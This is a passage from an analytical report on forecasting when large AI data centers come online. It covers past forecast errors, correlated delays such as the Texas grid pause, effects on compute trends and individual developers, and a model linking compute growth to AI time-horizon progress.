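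If the owner has deferred the 2 GW, the forecaster might assume no chance of meeting the target date, a 50% chance that a site ever opens, and a 60% chance that a site that does open will do so within a year after the target date. The forecast then falls by 1.08 GW for the target date and by 1.02 GW for a year later. If the chips went to another buyer with a powered hall, the total stays about the same on both dates.

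### How past forecasts turned out

Even careful forecasts of sites already under construction have been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. We can check those dates against its later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power at its usual ratios of 1.2 or 1.4.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
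| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months late |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by late November | At least 8 months late |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by late November | At least 6 months late |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About November 2026 | About 4 months late |

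None of the five met its date, and three were two to four months late. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin also opened about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. If early and late results were equally likely and independent, the chance of six late results in a row would be 1 in 64.

The two worst results partly reflect changes in how Epoch AI measured the sites. Epoch AI had described the Atlanta site as a borderline case from the start. In April 2026, it removed six buildings from its count for Prometheus because they weren't part of the AI facility it was tracking, according to its *Changelog*.

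Epoch AI's forecast for the Abilene campus improved after new evidence arrived. In April, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running there. Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. By early November, it estimated that the campus had 824 MW of IT power, about what eight buildings would need.

Forecast dates can also be too late. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* listed Meta's Hyperion campus, at more than 1.5 GW, as expected in late 2029 or 2030. By September 2026, Epoch AI projected 1,676 MW of IT power there in January 2028. Hyperion has not opened yet, so only the forecast has changed.

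Scores for wider AI forecasts are mixed too. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. That figure mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most of these predictions were not about data centers, so they are a poor basis for adjusting a data center's opening date.

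Adding about three months to a forecast like Epoch AI's would have improved it in 2026 for a large US site already under construction. ERCOT's record suggests adding about seven months to the dates that customers give utilities.

### When projects fail together

The expected total is the same whether projects succeed independently or not, but the range around it can be very different. Take ten 1 GW projects, each with a 30% chance of missing its date. On average, 7 GW opens on time. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the average, is:

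standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

Here *n* is the number of projects, *p* is the chance that each one is late, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of 0 means one project being late doesn't change the chance that another is, and a correlation of 1 means the projects are either all late or all on time.

- If the projects are independent, the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.4 GW.
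- If the correlation is 0.5, it is √(2.1 × 5.5), or about 3.4 GW.

One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for a single event to make all ten projects late or all ten on time in half of cases, and for each project's outcome to be independent in the other half. All ten are then late about 15% of the time. If the outcomes were always independent, all ten would be late about six times in a million.

Spreading the same 10 GW over more sites reduces only the uncertainty that comes from independent problems. With a hundred projects of 0.1 GW each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 GW if their delays are independent, but only to 3.3 GW if the correlation between them is 0.5.

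A chip shortage can have the opposite effect. If suppliers have exactly enough chips for seven of the ten campuses, each campus still has a 30% chance of missing out, but the total is always 7 GW. When one campus misses out, another gets its chips, so the correlation between delays is slightly negative and the standard deviation of the total is zero. The forecaster's uncertainty is then about how many chips suppliers will make, because which campuses get them makes little difference to the total.

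A single decision can delay many projects at once, as happened in Texas. On 3 August 2026 the governor ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and ERCOT stopped approving live power for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, regardless of how good their builders were or whether they had all their chips. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 such sites that were due to start by the end of the year and had completed every other step. Together they would need 6,608 MW at their peak over five years.

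A forecast could easily overstate the effect of the pause. Because the 6,608 MW is what the sites will eventually need, much less would have come online in 2026. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, and in April ERCOT had counted 157 of them, totaling about 8,766 MW.

ERCOT plans to file its findings on 10 December, and state regulators will meet a week later. If the pause ends then, a site ready in early August will have lost four and a half months, and one ready in mid-November will have lost one month. Many sites could then open at about the same time, which would lower the number of openings in 2026 and raise it in early 2027. A forecaster who treated the 17 delays as separate construction problems would spread those openings over too long a period.

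Future rules could link projects in the same way, because most of the 191 GW of planned capacity that Wilden reports as newly at risk is in three states.

### What a slip does to the trend

Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7). It also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

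If a whole trend slips, the share of the expected level that remains at a given date is:

share remaining = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay to the whole trend | Power of the largest site | Computing capacity of the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 66% | 55% |
| 12 months | 44% | 30% |

A single late site rarely has this effect, because another site usually holds the record or soon takes it. In June 2026, Colossus 2 took the power record with 946 MW, but New Carlisle had already reached 910 MW in March. If Colossus 2 had been six months late, the record would have been only 4% lower until October, when New Carlisle grew to 1,037 MW.

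A delay matters more when few other large sites are due soon after. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 in computing capacity until the second half of 2027. It projected that a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring the record for site capacity back to its trend in November 2027, and that Hyperion would slightly exceed it in January 2028. If only Cedar Rapids were six months late, Hyperion would return the record to its trend about six weeks after the original date. If one cause delayed both sites, the record could stay well below the trend into the spring of 2028.

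A forecast should also distinguish a one-time slip from slower growth. If every future site opens six months late, capacity stays six months behind the original trend but grows as fast as before. If the delays keep getting longer, growth slows. For instance, if each year of planned growth takes 14 months, power capacity doubles in almost 12 months instead of 10.

Some evidence suggests that growth will slow. The three record sites that Epoch AI projects for 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts, and a separate fit to the planned sites gives growth of 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because it rests on five planned sites. The historical trend is also uncertain because it comes from six records. When Epoch AI varied the dates and power of those records within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold. One site's six-month delay is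 well within that uncertainty.

Abilene, the largest site, has 824 MW, about 5% of the 15.1 GW of IT power at the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Those sites hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so losing the whole campus for six months would lower world capacity by 2% or 3%.

### One developer's capacity

A late data center can reduce the computing capacity of the AI developer that planned to use it much more than it reduces the world's. But the developer may lose almost nothing if it can rent capacity elsewhere.

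At the end of 2025, there was plenty of AI computing capacity to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity, and that the five developers with the most capacity together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

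A developer can add capacity quickly by renting it from another company. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone could have increased its capacity by up to 30%. The deal didn't change world capacity, because it only moved existing computing capacity from xAI to Anthropic.

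A forecaster should track each developer's capacity separately from the world's total. If a developer rents 0.7 GW elsewhere because its new 1 GW campus is late, the developer is 0.3 GW short, other users are 0.7 GW short, and the world is 1 GW short.

Renting computing capacity will probably get harder. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May, when Epoch AI published its estimates. The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were growing faster than the industry. If they start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples, together they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. By then they could replace a late campus only by taking capacity from each other or from the few users left, so delays across the industry would delay them too.

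### Slower computing growth and AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how a computing slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the research group METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given success rate. At a 50% rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

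Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, which also take computing. Both the time horizon and total research computing have grown at steady rates, and from this the researchers derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future computing growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth)

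If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon at 50% success then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month mark comes seven years later than the past trend implies. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. The data end in 2025, so the lengths of these delays are more useful than the dates.

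The rule depends on three main assumptions.

- **Computing limits research.** The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms quickly without more computing. If they can, a shortage of data centers would slow progress much less. Adding human researchers to the model changes little: halving computing growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
- **Extra computing keeps paying off at the same rate.** The researchers tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stayed the same and the amount of computing varied. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had trained each model. There were signs of diminishing returns at the top. Allowing for those lengthens the delay to a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.
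- **The split stays the same.** Training and experiments keep their shares of total research computing.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their test decisive. The slowdown they modeled also hadn't started by 2026, when Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing again.

These long delays come from years of slower growth, so they shouldn't be applied to a single late campus. A one-time shortfall puts a developer behind its plan by:

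months behind = doubling time × log₂(planned computing ÷ actual computing)

If a developer quadruples its computing capacity every year and a late campus leaves it with 10% less than planned, it is about 0.9 months behind. In the model, its AI systems would reach each milestone roughly a month late, and the developer would catch up after the campus opened.
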